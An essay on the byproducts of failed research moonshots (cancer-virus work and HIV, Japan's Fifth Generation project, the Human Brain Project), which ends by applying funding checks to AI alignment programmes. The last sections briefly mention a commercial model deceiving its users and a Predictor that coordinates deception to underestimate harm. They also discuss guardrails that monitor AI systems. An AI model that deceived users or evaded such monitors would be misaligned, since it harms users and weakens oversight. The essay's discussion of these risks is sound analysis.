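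In 1983 Luc Montagnier and Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, found a new retrovirus in cells from a patient. They used the method Gallo had described for HTLV, according to Vahlne (2009) in *A historical reflection on the discovery of human retroviruses*. In 1983 and 1984 Gallo's group isolated a retrovirus from 48 patients and used a blood test to link it to AIDS, according to *40 years of the human T-cell leukemia virus*. The two viruses turned out to be the same. By 1985 blood banks had a test, scientists had sequenced the virus's genes, and treatment with AZT, a drug that blocks reverse transcriptase, had begun.

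### What the programme caused and what it used

The cancer programme did not cause all of this. Temin published his idea the year the programme began, too early for it to have influenced him, and he was following up his own experiments on Rous's virus. Once he and Baltimore had found reverse transcriptase, anyone studying retroviruses could use it. The programme's interest in exploiting the discovery doesn't make it a byproduct of the programme.

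The research on cats had several sources of money, so Francis could have made the connection to cats even if the federal programme had been much smaller. The Cancer Research Institute's *When AIDS Was a Cancer*, which tells much of this story, says that the institute, a private charity, paid for the development of Hardy's blood test. It doesn't say which steps the federal programme paid for, and a charity writing about its own grantees has a reason to emphasise their work.

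The programme has a better claim to some of the credit for Gallo's methods. He worked on the same question at the institute that ran it, and he discovered interleukin-2 while it was still running. But he could also have received ordinary institute money, and he carried on after most of his colleagues had lost interest. The programme's strongest and most general claim is that it made tumour viruses a large and well-funded subject for 15 years, so in 1981 there were enough retrovirus experts for a few of them to recognise a retrovirus.

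The search may also have made HTLV-I harder to discover. *Reflections on Some of the Exceptional Features of HTLV-1 and HTLV-1 Research* says the hostility to HTLV-I came partly from earlier reports of retroviruses in many human cancers, which other researchers couldn't confirm. By the end of the 1970s, the field had generalized too much from its failures.

Vahlne doubted that anyone would have been looking for a retrovirus in AIDS patients if Gallo had not already found HTLV-I. The Cancer Research Institute claims more cautiously that scientists would probably not have found the cause "when they did". The cautious claim is better, because somebody would almost certainly have found HIV eventually. Any months saved were unusually valuable, since people were catching the virus from transfusions until blood banks could screen for it. If cancer-virus research as a whole saved two years, and the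 federal programme was responsible for a quarter of that, the programme saved six months. Both numbers are guesses, because nobody can know what would have happened without the programme. Even a much smaller share might have been worth a good part of the cost.

### Comparing the three

| | Apollo | Star Wars | Cancer-virus programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main byproducts | Larger contractors, faster development of existing technology | Components, materials and instruments | Specialists, laboratory methods, oncogenes |
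| Time before they mattered | Mostly during the programme | A few years | Up to 20 years |
| How well people predicted them | Growth at contractors yes, wider growth no | Hugely overestimated | Largely a surprise |
| Evidence | A careful comparison, limited to manufacturing | The agency's own list | Detailed histories, but no comparison |

The largest forecast of spillovers has the weakest evidence behind it, while the strongest evidence shows only a modest effect. This doesn't prove that spillovers are usually small, because the method that worked for Apollo would have missed most of the cancer programme's benefits, which came through a few dozen people and a disease no one had heard of.

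It was not a pure accident, however, because retroviruses were important in animals, and *Interview with a Retrovirologist* reports that researchers had long wondered whether one caused disease in people. A funder could not have predicted AIDS but could have predicted that studying an important, poorly understood kind of virus might be useful. The best comparison in alignment may be a group that understands an unusual kind of AI failure before it becomes urgent. People who had studied deliberately misaligned models, for example, would be ready if a commercial model began to deceive its users. This argument works only for subjects that are likely to matter whether or not the programme succeeds.

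The direct-purchase test also supports trained people and general methods more than lists of products. Most of SDI's products would fail it, since a funder who wanted a better brake light could have paid an engineer to develop one. A test for the AIDS virus would pass, because nobody could have ordered one in 1964.

### The cases people remember

These three programmes are a poor sample of grand projects because people still talk about them. If AIDS had not appeared when it did, or if HIV had not been a retrovirus, people would probably remember the cancer programme, if at all, as a waste of money. Nobody writes the history of programmes of the same size that left nothing useful. Even Japan's Fifth Generation project did better than that, yet people arguing for ambitious research seldom mention it alongside the HIV example.

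Selection bias also affects the evidence within each programme. The Chapman study started from technologies that NASA had chosen to advertise, and SDI's report presented what it called representative successes. An agency with several thousand research projects can find 50 good ones even if the average project is worth little.

Suppose that one failed programme in 20 leaves a byproduct worth 10 units and the others leave 0.1 each. The average is about 0.6, far less than the famous case suggests and more than a typical failure leaves. A funder needs the average, which depends almost entirely on how often a failure leaves a valuable byproduct. Nobody knows that frequency for large research programmes, because nobody has listed all the failures and followed each one for twenty years.

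## Whether spillover claims are rationalizations after the fact

When a programme misses its goal, its supporters have a strong incentive to look for something good in its results. Critics charge that supporters pick the best result and then present it as what the money was for. This is post hoc rationalization, though the people who do it may believe what they say.

People can rationalize a failure with real achievements as easily as with imaginary ones, so a useful byproduct doesn't refute the charge that spillover claims are rationalizations. To test this, a funder has to compare what supporters say now with what they said before anyone knew the result.

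### Why the remains look so good

Any large programme can produce a list of impressive results, as NASA and SDI did. The European Union's Human Brain Project led to more than 3,000 publications, according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). If one ordinary paper in 500 is outstanding, 3,000 ordinary papers will include about six. Pointing to six outstanding papers therefore doesn't show that the project did better than ordinary research.

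Survivorship bias affects staff interviews as well as the selection of programmes. People who think a programme is going wrong tend to leave, so an evaluator who interviews the staff at the end hears mostly from those who were content to stay. In a narrow field, the people who know enough to judge the work have often collaborated with the researchers or hope for money from the same funder.

These biases make a claim of success less informative. Suppose that 30 of every 100 failed programmes leave something of real value. If supporters claim success for 28 of those 30 and for 56 of the other 70, only 28 of the 84 claims are true, so such a claim raises the probability of real value from 30% to 33%. If an outsider praises 21 of the 30 valuable programmes and 14 of the other 70, that praise raises the probability to 60%, even though the outsider overlooks nine valuable programmes.

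In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr described a similar habit among scientists, which he called HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A researcher finds an unexpected pattern in her data and writes the paper as if she had predicted it. Someone who tests 20 false hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of getting at least one statistically significant result, and readers who see only that result can't tell it from a successful prediction. Exploring the data is fine if the researcher reports the pattern as unexpected and tests it again on new data.

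The comparison with chance patterns in data isn't exact, because a chance pattern usually disappears when somebody repeats the study, while software from a failed project still runs. Finding value late casts doubt on the claim that the programme was meant to produce the byproduct, though little on the byproduct itself. It also casts doubt on any forecast that the next programme will produce something as good, and funders need that forecast to decide what to support.

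### Four checks

Four questions help to separate a fair estimate from an excuse.

1. Did anyone name the byproduct in advance? Documents from the time count for more than later recollections, and a long list of possible benefits counts for less than a short one, because some item on a long list will probably come true.
2. Would its absence have counted against the programme? Nobody calls a telescope a failure because it trained no engineers, so the engineers are a bonus and were not part of the case for building it.
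3. Does it pass the direct-purchase test?
4. Who judged it? Praise from a critic is worth more than praise from a supporter, and a supporter's criticism is worth more than a critic's.

A claim can fail one of these checks and still be true, but the more checks it fails, the more a funder has to take the claimant's word for it.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 the Japanese government set up a research institute, ICOT, to develop what it called the fifth generation of computers, which would reason from stored knowledge using many processors at once. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces a later account of the plan by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of ICOT's research centre. The planners wanted a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. An inference is a single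 step of reasoning, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. The project cost about ¥54 billion ($417 million) over 11 years, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

The planners also had much grander hopes. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the main committee, wrote in 1982 that the machines' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being". Early in the project, Gaines quoted him in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* and wondered whether the project's spin-offs would matter more than its goals.

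By 1992 ICOT had met the specific target but not the grand one. A New York Times story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* said the project had failed to meet many of its goals or to produce technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's research director, said that critics who had once called the project reckless now complained that it had not achieved "such grand goals".

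That June, ICOT held a workshop in a Tokyo hotel to collect opinions on the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the overseas guests as leading scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the work. Fuchi chaired the workshop and hosted the buffet. Ten of the guests each had ten minutes to present an evaluation.

Several reviewers disclosed ties to the project. Keith Clark had helped invent the kind of programming language that ICOT adopted, and in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992) he admitted to "a vested interest". Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, hoped that having run a similar European laboratory would not distort his comments. He thought the scientific success was beyond dispute but found the benefits to society smaller than some had expected.

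Wolfgang Bibel had shared Fuchi's vision of logic-based computing since 1979. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), he called the project "an outstanding success". He conceded that its economic impact so far was "probably close to zero" but thought its long-run impact would probably be enormous. He gave no date for that impact, so his prediction could not be proved wrong by waiting.

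The reviewers' criticisms are more informative because the reviewers were sympathetic to the project. In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren praised the machine's speed, since the best logic programming systems had managed at most 40,000 inferences a second when the project began. But he wrote that the original announcement had raised expectations the project "could never have satisfied". He also thought ordinary commercial processors had caught up with ICOT's earlier specialised machines. In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, Haridi and Sundstrom called the project "unfinished". Most of its software ran only on ICOT's own hardware, so other researchers couldn't easily use it.

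Alain Michard, of the French research institute INRIA, was probably the reviewer with the least connection to ICOT, and had never met its researchers before that week. In *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Michard (1992) admired the machine but was less impressed by the applications, because others had built similar ones on ordinary computers.

#### What the checks say about it

The inference machine easily passes the first two checks, because the planners had set a numerical target for its speed and everyone would have noticed if it had fallen short. It does worse on the direct-purchase test if Warren was right about commercial processors. He also thought commercial parallel computers might soon come close to ICOT's final machine.

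The claim about trained engineers is weak on the same two checks. Furukawa's summary of the plan lists a machine, a set of technologies and a timetable, but no number of people to train. Tick, who had worked closely with ICOT's staff, called the new generation of computer scientists a "side effect" in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992). Estimates of their number also varied. Ishikawa wrote that the project employed about 100 young engineers, while the New York Times said it had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands.

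Judged only as training, the project cost $4.2 million per engineer on Ishikawa's figure, or $417,000 if there were 1,000 engineers. A doctorate abroad would have cost far less than the first amount and probably less than the second. Tick did report that engineers from rival companies worked side by side, a benefit that a funder would have found hard to buy. Several later changed employers, which was unusual in a country where many people expected to stay with one company for life.

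The reviewers also gave ICOT credit for provoking other countries into funding computer research, including the Alvey programme in Britain and a consortium of American companies. This was a benefit if Japan wanted to contribute to world science, but it was a setback if Japan wanted its companies to overtake their rivals, because the rivals received new money.

Four years later, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argued in *Japan's technology policy* that critics had misjudged the project because improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal". Nakamura and Shibuya instead judged it by its effect on academic research, its international spillovers and its success in supporting work that private investors were reluctant to fund, and concluded that it had fulfilled its main objective.

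Early documents offer some support for their account. Gaines quotes a 1983 ICOT statement about contributing "to the benefit of all humankind". Furukawa recalled that in 1979–81 officials were discussing a shift from catching up commercially to riskier research with worldwide scientific value, though he wrote this after the project ended. Garvey, who studied why people remember the project as a failure, agrees that it planned no commercial products and that American experts had portrayed it as an economic threat.

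*The fifth generation project*, a visitor's report from the early years, already presents ICOT as part of Japan's effort to become a leader in the computer industry. Gaines inferred that the project's logic was commercial, though this was not official policy. He thought chip makers would soon need a huge consumer market and so needed computers that anyone could use.

The argument over competitiveness also obscures a clearer failure. Moto-oka had promised machines with human-like intelligence, but none of the three standards in the 1996 paper measures how well the machines could think. Nakamura and Shibuya could fairly say that basic research had been one of the aims, but their choice of which aims to count is harder to defend because they made it after the results were known.

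### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project began in October 2013. *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 Scientific American article first published by Nature, reports that the project's founder, Henry Markram, said it could simulate a human brain, cell by cell, within a decade. The original grant proposal was more careful, promising computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

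Many neuroscientists thought Markram's goal was far-fetched. In 2014 he and two other leaders cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left the project. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest to the European Commission, and the number later grew to several hundred. A 27-member committee recommended that the project set "concrete and achievable" objectives and restore the research on cognition. In February 2015 the project's board replaced the three leaders with a larger group.

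From then on the project focused increasingly on what became EBRAINS, an online platform that gives researchers data, brain models, software and computing power. The project spent €607 million in all. Pipa and colleagues describe this as EU funding, but Scientific American says only €406 million came from the EU.

The project did not simulate a human brain. "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain," said Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist and project member. Fred Wolf, who left after signing the protest letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough in ten years. David Hansel, who was not part of the project, complained that it never had a list of reasonable questions to answer.

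In the official assessment, by contrast, Pipa and colleagues credit the project with "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience" and a transformative effect on several fields. They describe its specific objective as building the infrastructure. In their history of the project, they quote the promise to emulate the brain, but they don't judge the project by it.

#### What the checks say about it

EBRAINS does fairly well on the first check, because the grant proposal promised infrastructure. It also does well on the second, at least for the years after the restructuring. The project publicly changed its objectives with eight years left to run, much as a scientist might register a new hypothesis before collecting data. Its leaders would have had little to show for those years if the platform had not worked.

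The direct-purchase test is harder to apply. In January 2024 the Commission began a €38 million project to develop EBRAINS further until 2026, or roughly €13 million a year. At that rate, ten years of work on the platform would cost about €130 million, a fifth of the €607 million the Human Brain Project spent. The comparison is rough because the new project started with ten years' worth of data and tools. Still, a funder who wanted only the platform could probably have had it for much less than the project spent. Other results, such as a detailed atlas of the human brain, have to justify the rest of the spending.

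The assessment's weakest point is who carried it out. The Commission, which had paid for the project, appointed the five panelists, and its officials assisted them. The panelists worked outside the project but had taken part in its periodic reviews. Their evidence included the project's own final report and brochures. The interviews they list were all with people inside the consortium, and none were with the 18 laboratories that left.

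The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) presented a €38 million grant as a response to the Human Brain Project's success. But in 2023 the Commission had turned down an application for the same amount, then reopened the call. The panel finished writing in July 2024, six months after the newly funded project began, and the assessment went online in September.

Some of the panel's figures are also generous. It credits the project with 12 new start-ups, but its own table marks two of them "key user only". The panel reports that the project exceeded nine of its 15 self-set performance targets, but its summary leaves out the results for the other six.

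People with less at stake have praised some of the same results. John Ngai, who directs the American BRAIN Initiative, called EBRAINS a valuable tool. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who was not part of the project and criticised its early years, said it had created communities of scientists with common goals, which he called "an enduring legacy". Their brief comments are better evidence for the value of the platform and the communities than the panel's long report.

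O'Leary also doubted that the project would have been funded without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, some supporters may have wanted the infrastructure all along and used the simulated brain to sell it. Their praise for EBRAINS now would not be a rationalization, but their original pitch would have been misleading.

### Benefits nobody could have named

Defenders of basic research reasonably reply that the most valuable results are often the ones nobody expected, so a benefit that fails the first check may still be genuine. Someone applying the checks in 1980 would have dismissed the idea that cancer-virus research might help with an unknown disease. On this view, a funder should estimate how much unexpected results are worth on average and credit every programme with that amount, rather than ask each one to predict its own.

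Averaging over all research is a legitimate way to count spillovers because it doesn't depend on choosing the best cases afterwards. But the average applies to ordinary projects too. If the ordinary project in the worked example also gets 1.47 units for byproducts, the moonshot would need byproducts worth 3.47 units, more than twice as much, to catch up.

With the previous section's invented figures, the moonshot would draw level only if about one failure in three, rather than one in 20, left a 10-unit byproduct. That rate seems high. The Human Brain Project's best candidate may be a computer model of individual patients' brains that helps surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. A trial with 356 patients was testing it, and the panel was still waiting for the results in 2024. The Fifth Generation project has no obvious candidate.

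Moonshots could still have unusually large spillovers. Pipa and colleagues argue that smaller projects, which usually draw on one or two disciplines, could not have brought so many fields together. That is plausible for shared data and software, which small teams would have trouble building separately. But the panel gives no comparison with a set of smaller grants, and in the careful comparison for Apollo, the program's spending produced no more growth than other government purchases.

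A fixed goal may also make surprises less likely. Haridi and Sundstrom thought ICOT had advanced the field in its early and middle years but spent the last four mostly building prototypes of what it had already envisioned. From 1985 the industry was moving toward general-purpose hardware, and ICOT's plan was too rigid to adapt. Warren also complained that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance. If the best benefits are unforeseeable, committing hundreds of people to one goal for a decade may be a poor way to find them.

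The Human Brain Project avoided some of this by changing direction. The panel praised the change as flexibility, while critics called it a lack of focus. Both could be right, since the freedom to pursue unexpected findings makes any particular goal harder to reach. But the more a moonshot gains from that freedom, the more it resembles ordinary research with a large budget, and the less its ambitious goal has to do with the result.

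### Claims made for alignment programmes

Alignment researchers have often done better on the first check than the two projects' defenders, because they wrote down their expectations early. Before MIRI announced logical induction, it had said it wanted a theory of reasoning, so calling the result progress toward that theory is not a rationalization. It would be a rationalization to claim that the result has made AI safer, which was MIRI's reason for wanting the theory and has not happened yet.

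ARIA's move to cybersecurity resembles the Human Brain Project's restructuring. The programme announced its new goal before anyone knew the results, so an evaluator can fairly judge the money spent after the announcement by that goal. But describing secure software as the programme's objective from the start would be a rationalization.

Other claims are too vague to be proved wrong. OpenAI hoped in a footnote that its Superalignment team would at least help others to plan, but it never said what that help would be. Christiano's account of why he began working on human feedback in 2017 dates from 2023, after ChatGPT had made the work controversial. It may be accurate, but notes or proposals from 2017 would be better evidence.

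The second check is hardest to apply to claims about trained people, because programmes rarely say how many researchers they expect to produce. The organiser of Conjecture's Refine, however, decided in advance what kind of researcher it should produce, and called it a failure by that standard even though participants found it useful.

For most alignment programmes, the weakest part of a spillover claim is who judged it, since the field is small and nearly everyone qualified to assess a result knows the people who produced it. The MIRI employee who called the agent foundations work "a slam dunk" was answering questions from donors. An insider's judgment can still be credible when it counts against their own work, as it did when researchers published their finding that sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods.

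In 1992, Michard told ICOT that the number of outsiders using its software would be "a very clear sign" of whether the team maintaining it had succeeded. This test needs no expert panel, and an evaluator could apply it to ARIA's proof tools once they are finished.

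## Designing programmes whose partial success is useful

ICOT wrote most of its software for machines that only it had, which made it hard to pass the test Michard proposed years later. Early planning choices like this largely determine what outsiders can use if a programme falls short.

### Choices that leave more behind

A planner can choose parts that would work without the rest of the programme. X, the "moonshot factory" of Google's parent company Alphabet, ran a project called Loon that tried to bring internet access to remote places using balloons near the edge of space. Loon closed in 2021, but its balloons had passed data to one another by laser. A laser link needs only a clear line between two terminals, so engineers could adapt it for use on the ground in a project called Taara. According to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet spins off Taara laser powered networking venture* (2025), the Taara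 device is about the size of a traffic light and takes a few hours to set up, while laying fibre-optic cable can take years. Taara is now an independent company and launched a newer product in 2026, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Taara Launches Photonics Communications Platform*.

Outside users can find faults early and keep the work going if the original funder leaves. Programmes that had outside users from the start are hard to find, and the nearest case is the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. According to Issues in Science and Technology, nanotechnology has so many uses that several federal agencies could include it in their own research without getting in each other's way, and they shared responsibility for showing results. But the agencies also funded the research they used, so the case doesn't show how much outside users would have helped.

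Open release lets other people pick up the work, as long as they can read the files. The team behind Makani, another project that X supported, spent 13 years developing large kites that generated electricity by flying in loops. Makani ended in 2020 because it couldn't find enough investment, according to X. The team then put its code, flight simulator, flight logs and technical videos online, with copies at the Internet Archive. X's *The Makani Collection* also includes a promise not to enforce the project's patents. TU Delft's *13 years of Makani airborne wind energy knowledge available open source* counts 127 patents, while *After Highflyer Crashes, Airborne Wind Energy Regroups* gives more than 400, perhaps because it includes applications. Six days after the release, Kitekraft, a rival developer, called it a "treasure chest" in *Taking over the Baton from Makani* (2020). This shows that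 a competitor expected to use the material, but not that it did.

Makani also documented its failures well. *The Energy Kite Report, Part 1* includes a "critical retrospective" on the autopilot and an analysis of why the kites lost power. *Part 3* contains an investigation into the loss of a kite and presentations on lessons from test flights between 2016 and 2019. The engineers prepared those presentations while the project was still running. But Alphabet announced the closure early in 2020 and the collection came out in September, so a budget for this work probably has to cover several months after everything else stops.

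Predictions recorded in advance are useful only if they are specific. David Dalrymple's forecast about emulating the worm gave a date, 2020, so anyone can see that he was wrong. But it covered only the final result, so it doesn't show which step he misjudged. A separate forecast of when microscopes could record many neurons at once would have shown whether the instruments or the biology had delayed him.

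### Intelligible failure

Adam Russell, an anthropologist who had managed programmes at DARPA, briefly led ARPA-H, a new American health research agency, in 2022. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, he argues that such agencies must be able to use failure to find a way forward. A project that fails intelligibly shows which of its assumptions was wrong. He contrasts this with failure from carelessness or low standards, after which no one can tell whether the work contributed anything.

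Russell also distinguishes technical failures, in which something hard is tried and doesn't work, from mistakes. An agency that never has a technical failure may be making the mistake of playing safe. He reports an unofficial consensus that only about 5–30% of an agency's programmes should succeed. He wants managers to estimate each project's risk beforehand, investigate afterwards what went right and wrong, and track failure rates. He expects some of these proposals to prove wrong. He thinks the main obstacle is that publishing failures invites criticism of the agency.

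A failed programme is more useful to the next funder if it shows which assumption was wrong. Suppose a programme depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 70% chance of being true. There is a 34% chance that all three are true. If the researchers test only the finished system and it fails, each assumption is still 54% likely to be true, so the funder doesn't know which to replace. Replacing one at random with a new approach, also 70% likely to work, gives a second attempt about a 16% chance of success. If the researchers had tested each assumption separately and found that only one was wrong, replacing it would give a 70% chance.

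Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders directly against a simpler method. The autoencoders did worse, so the team could give them a lower priority without abandoning its other research on how models work internally.

A funder can also start with the assumption that looks weakest. Critics of the Human Genome Project said that existing sequencing methods could never handle a whole genome, so the project first paid for better technology. Critics of the Human Brain Project also said that the necessary technology didn't exist, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots*, that project never worked out how to reach its goal. This comparison benefits from hindsight, because sequencing technology might not have improved in time.

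### When a distant question beats a near one

A moonshot that succeeds can guide later researchers in a different way. Carnehl and Schneider (2024), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, built an economic model of this. Every research question is a point on an endless line, and questions close together tend to have similar answers. The answers form a path that wanders up and down at random without jumping, which mathematicians call Brownian motion. Knowledge consists of the few points on the path that researchers have found. People have to guess the rest, and their uncertainty depends on the known points nearby:

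beyond the last known point: uncertainty = distance from that point

between two known points: uncertainty = distance to one × distance to the other ÷ distance between them

People act on a guess only if its uncertainty is below some limit, set here at 1. A discovery is worth more if it brings uncertainty below the limit on more questions, and by a wider margin.

The most valuable single discovery beyond the last known point is 3 units away and is worth 1.5. A discovery 6 units away is worth only about 1.15, because the uncertainty in the middle of the gap is 3 × 3 ÷ 6 = 1.5, which is too high for anyone to act on a guess there. So the nearer question looks better at first.

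The next researcher's work can reverse that ranking. In one of Carnehl and Schneider's examples, a researcher who follows the near discovery goes another 2.1 units out rather than 3, because searching takes effort. That adds about 1.37, for a total of 2.87. A researcher who follows the distant discovery works in the middle of the gap, leaving two gaps of 3 units and bringing the total to 3.

The second researcher is also more likely to succeed after the distant discovery. The uncertainty at the middle of the gap is 1.5, compared with 2.1 at the new point beyond the near discovery, and finding an answer takes less effort when there is less uncertainty. The reward is also larger, at about 1.85 instead of 1.37. The chance of success matters because a failure in the model can end progress for good, since later researchers make the same choice and give up at the same point.

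A distant question is the better choice only if the funder is patient and research is moderately costly. If research cost nothing, researchers would choose the ideal distance and always succeed, so they wouldn't need an earlier discovery to guide them. If research is very expensive, the next researcher will probably fail even with that guidance, and the funder should take the larger immediate benefit of a nearer question. A discovery can also be too distant to help anyone. The two economists' plain-language summary for UC3Nomics, *How to incentivize those standing on the shoulders of giants?*, adds that moonshots make less sense in a crisis, when people need practical answers at once. A funder who expects dangerous AI within a few years is in roughly that position.

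A funder who rarely gets to choose the question should, under some further conditions, fill a remaining gap before starting another moonshot. For alignment, this could mean paying people to connect an existing theory to working systems before looking for a new one.

The model leaves out the most likely outcome of an alignment moonshot, which is that it never finds its answer. The funder controls the first researcher at no cost, so the distant discovery is always made. Carnehl and Schneider report that their main result holds in numerical tests that include the cost. But in their model, a search that finds nothing adds nothing to knowledge, so a failed programme can't guide anyone.

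The two economists justify this by noting that outsiders can't tell a careful search that found nothing from a careless one. Good records of the kind Russell wants would help with that. But the economists expect that people who could see a failure would conclude that the answer was more surprising than they had thought and choose a different question. Although that saves effort in most fields, in alignment it could drive people away from a problem that still needs solving, unless the records show that only one approach has failed.

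A funder can still apply the model to distant questions that somebody might answer, rather than to alignment as a whole. Logical induction answered one such question. It will inform other work only if people study the questions between it and practical AI, and few have done so.

### When the parts are not enough

Partial progress on safety may not be useful. A gatekeeper needs a world model, a specification and a proof, and with only two of them it guarantees nothing. A partial safeguard can also increase the danger if people trust it too much. If it halves the risk each time a company deploys an AI system but leads the company to deploy three times as often, the total risk rises by half.

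Pursuing useful partial results can also distract a programme from its goal. Russell uses the word "solvationism" for an agency's habit of choosing problems with ready solutions because doing so protects its reputation and budget. An alignment programme that has to show that it has outside users would face the same pressure. It could find customers for a monitoring tool this year, but few people will want a proof about superhuman AI until such systems exist.

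Defenders can reply that the fragments help fund further attempts, but the money may go to a different approach. Taara raised money when it left Alphabet, in a round led by Series X Capital, according to Silicon UK's *Alphabet Spins Out Taara To Challenge Musk's Starlink*. It still aims to connect hard-to-reach places, which was part of Loon's purpose, but the investors funded lasers, not another attempt with balloons. Makani's fragments may help a second attempt more directly, because they can save another kite company money.

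The reply also has to account for how much producing useful fragments lowers the programme's chance of reaching its goal. Suppose a programme has a 2% chance of success if it spends its whole budget on the goal, and 1.5% if it spends a quarter of the budget making fragments useful to outsiders. To make up the difference, the fragments need at least a one-in-three chance of leading to a second attempt that also has a 1.5% chance of success. Nothing is lost if the goal requires the fragment anyway, as with ARIA's proof checker, which a gatekeeper needs. A part that only outsiders want should have to pass the direct-purchase test.

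### Questions to ask before the grant

A funder can put these points to an applicant as questions, and keep the answers for comparison with the result.

1. Which assumptions does the plan depend on, which is most likely to be wrong, and what is the cheapest test of it?
2. Which parts would be useful if everything else failed, and who has agreed to try them?
3. Which parts would be useless or misleading alone, and how will users know?
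4. What byproducts does the applicant expect, by what date and with what probability, and how likely is somebody else to produce them by then?
5. What will the team release, in what format, who will maintain it, and what is too risky to publish?
6. How much money is reserved for writing up failures, even if the programme closes early?
7. How much of the budget can go to byproducts, and what result would make the team give up the original goal?

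In the fourth question, the funder asks the applicant to forecast the project's byproducts. The funder should write its own forecast before reading the applicant's and keep both. Comparing them with the outcome will show whose judgment to trust next time and make it harder for either side to claim later that a lucky result was the purpose of the grant.

### Applying them to Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an AI that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. Today's chatbots learn first to imitate human writing and then to give answers people approve of. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that both stages can give an AI goals that nobody chose.

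The proposed "Predictor" would estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Before training, software would turn a claim such as "the Earth is flat" into "someone wrote that the Earth is flat", which the Predictor would then have to explain. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would count as facts. Training would never reward the Predictor for what happened after people used its answers. A separate guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

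The case for safety rests on a limit:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Before training changes the Predictors, R is the largest share of them that is dangerous at any given level of error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers, which is unlikely to happen by chance. They think C is small because training isn't designed to push the Predictor toward that pattern. But training could favour it by accident, and they haven't measured R or C.

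The proposal is strong on the first question because it separates its assumptions clearly. Besides small values of C and R, it needs training data that nobody has slanted and a training process that never rewards real-world consequences. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, Bengio said LawZero would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also adapt existing models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. A failure of the adapted models would therefore reveal little about the theory.

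The guardrail could come first, since companies could use it to monitor other AI systems before LawZero built a complete agent. However, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) names no company that has agreed to try it. According to LawZero (2025), the Gates Foundation has funded its work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, so at least one outside funder already values some parts of the programme.

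The proposal's main weakness here is the risk of false confidence. The adapted models will be ready sooner than the version with the guarantees and could easily be mistaken for it. Even the full argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest errors or agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero says clearly in its announcement that its case rests on assumptions, but it also quotes a senior director calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring the most advanced AI systems. A funder could require developers to state which guarantees apply to each release.

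LawZero expects Scientist AI to be a guardrail and a research tool, but its announcement gives no dates or probabilities for either. A funder might forecast a 20% chance that an outside company will be using the guardrail every day by the end of 2028, and a 70% chance that an equally good monitor will exist by then without LawZero. If the two are independent, there is a 6% chance that the guardrail will be in daily use and that no equally good monitor will exist without LawZero. LawZero would probably give a higher estimate, and should publish it. A tool that speeds up research in general could also speed up research on more powerful AI, so the funder should ask for a forecast of that too.

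LawZero has raised about $35 million, but building a model as large as the leading ones would take billions. Wiblin reports that critics worry Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Bengio replies that it would be foolish to rely on one approach with so much at stake. That is a good reason to fund the small models, which could test LawZero's claim that safety and accuracy don't conflict. If honest small models are much less capable than ordinary ones, the funder can stop there. If they do well, the funder still won't know how rare dangerous Predictors are, because a small model may be incapable of the coordinated deception that the safety argument is meant to rule out.
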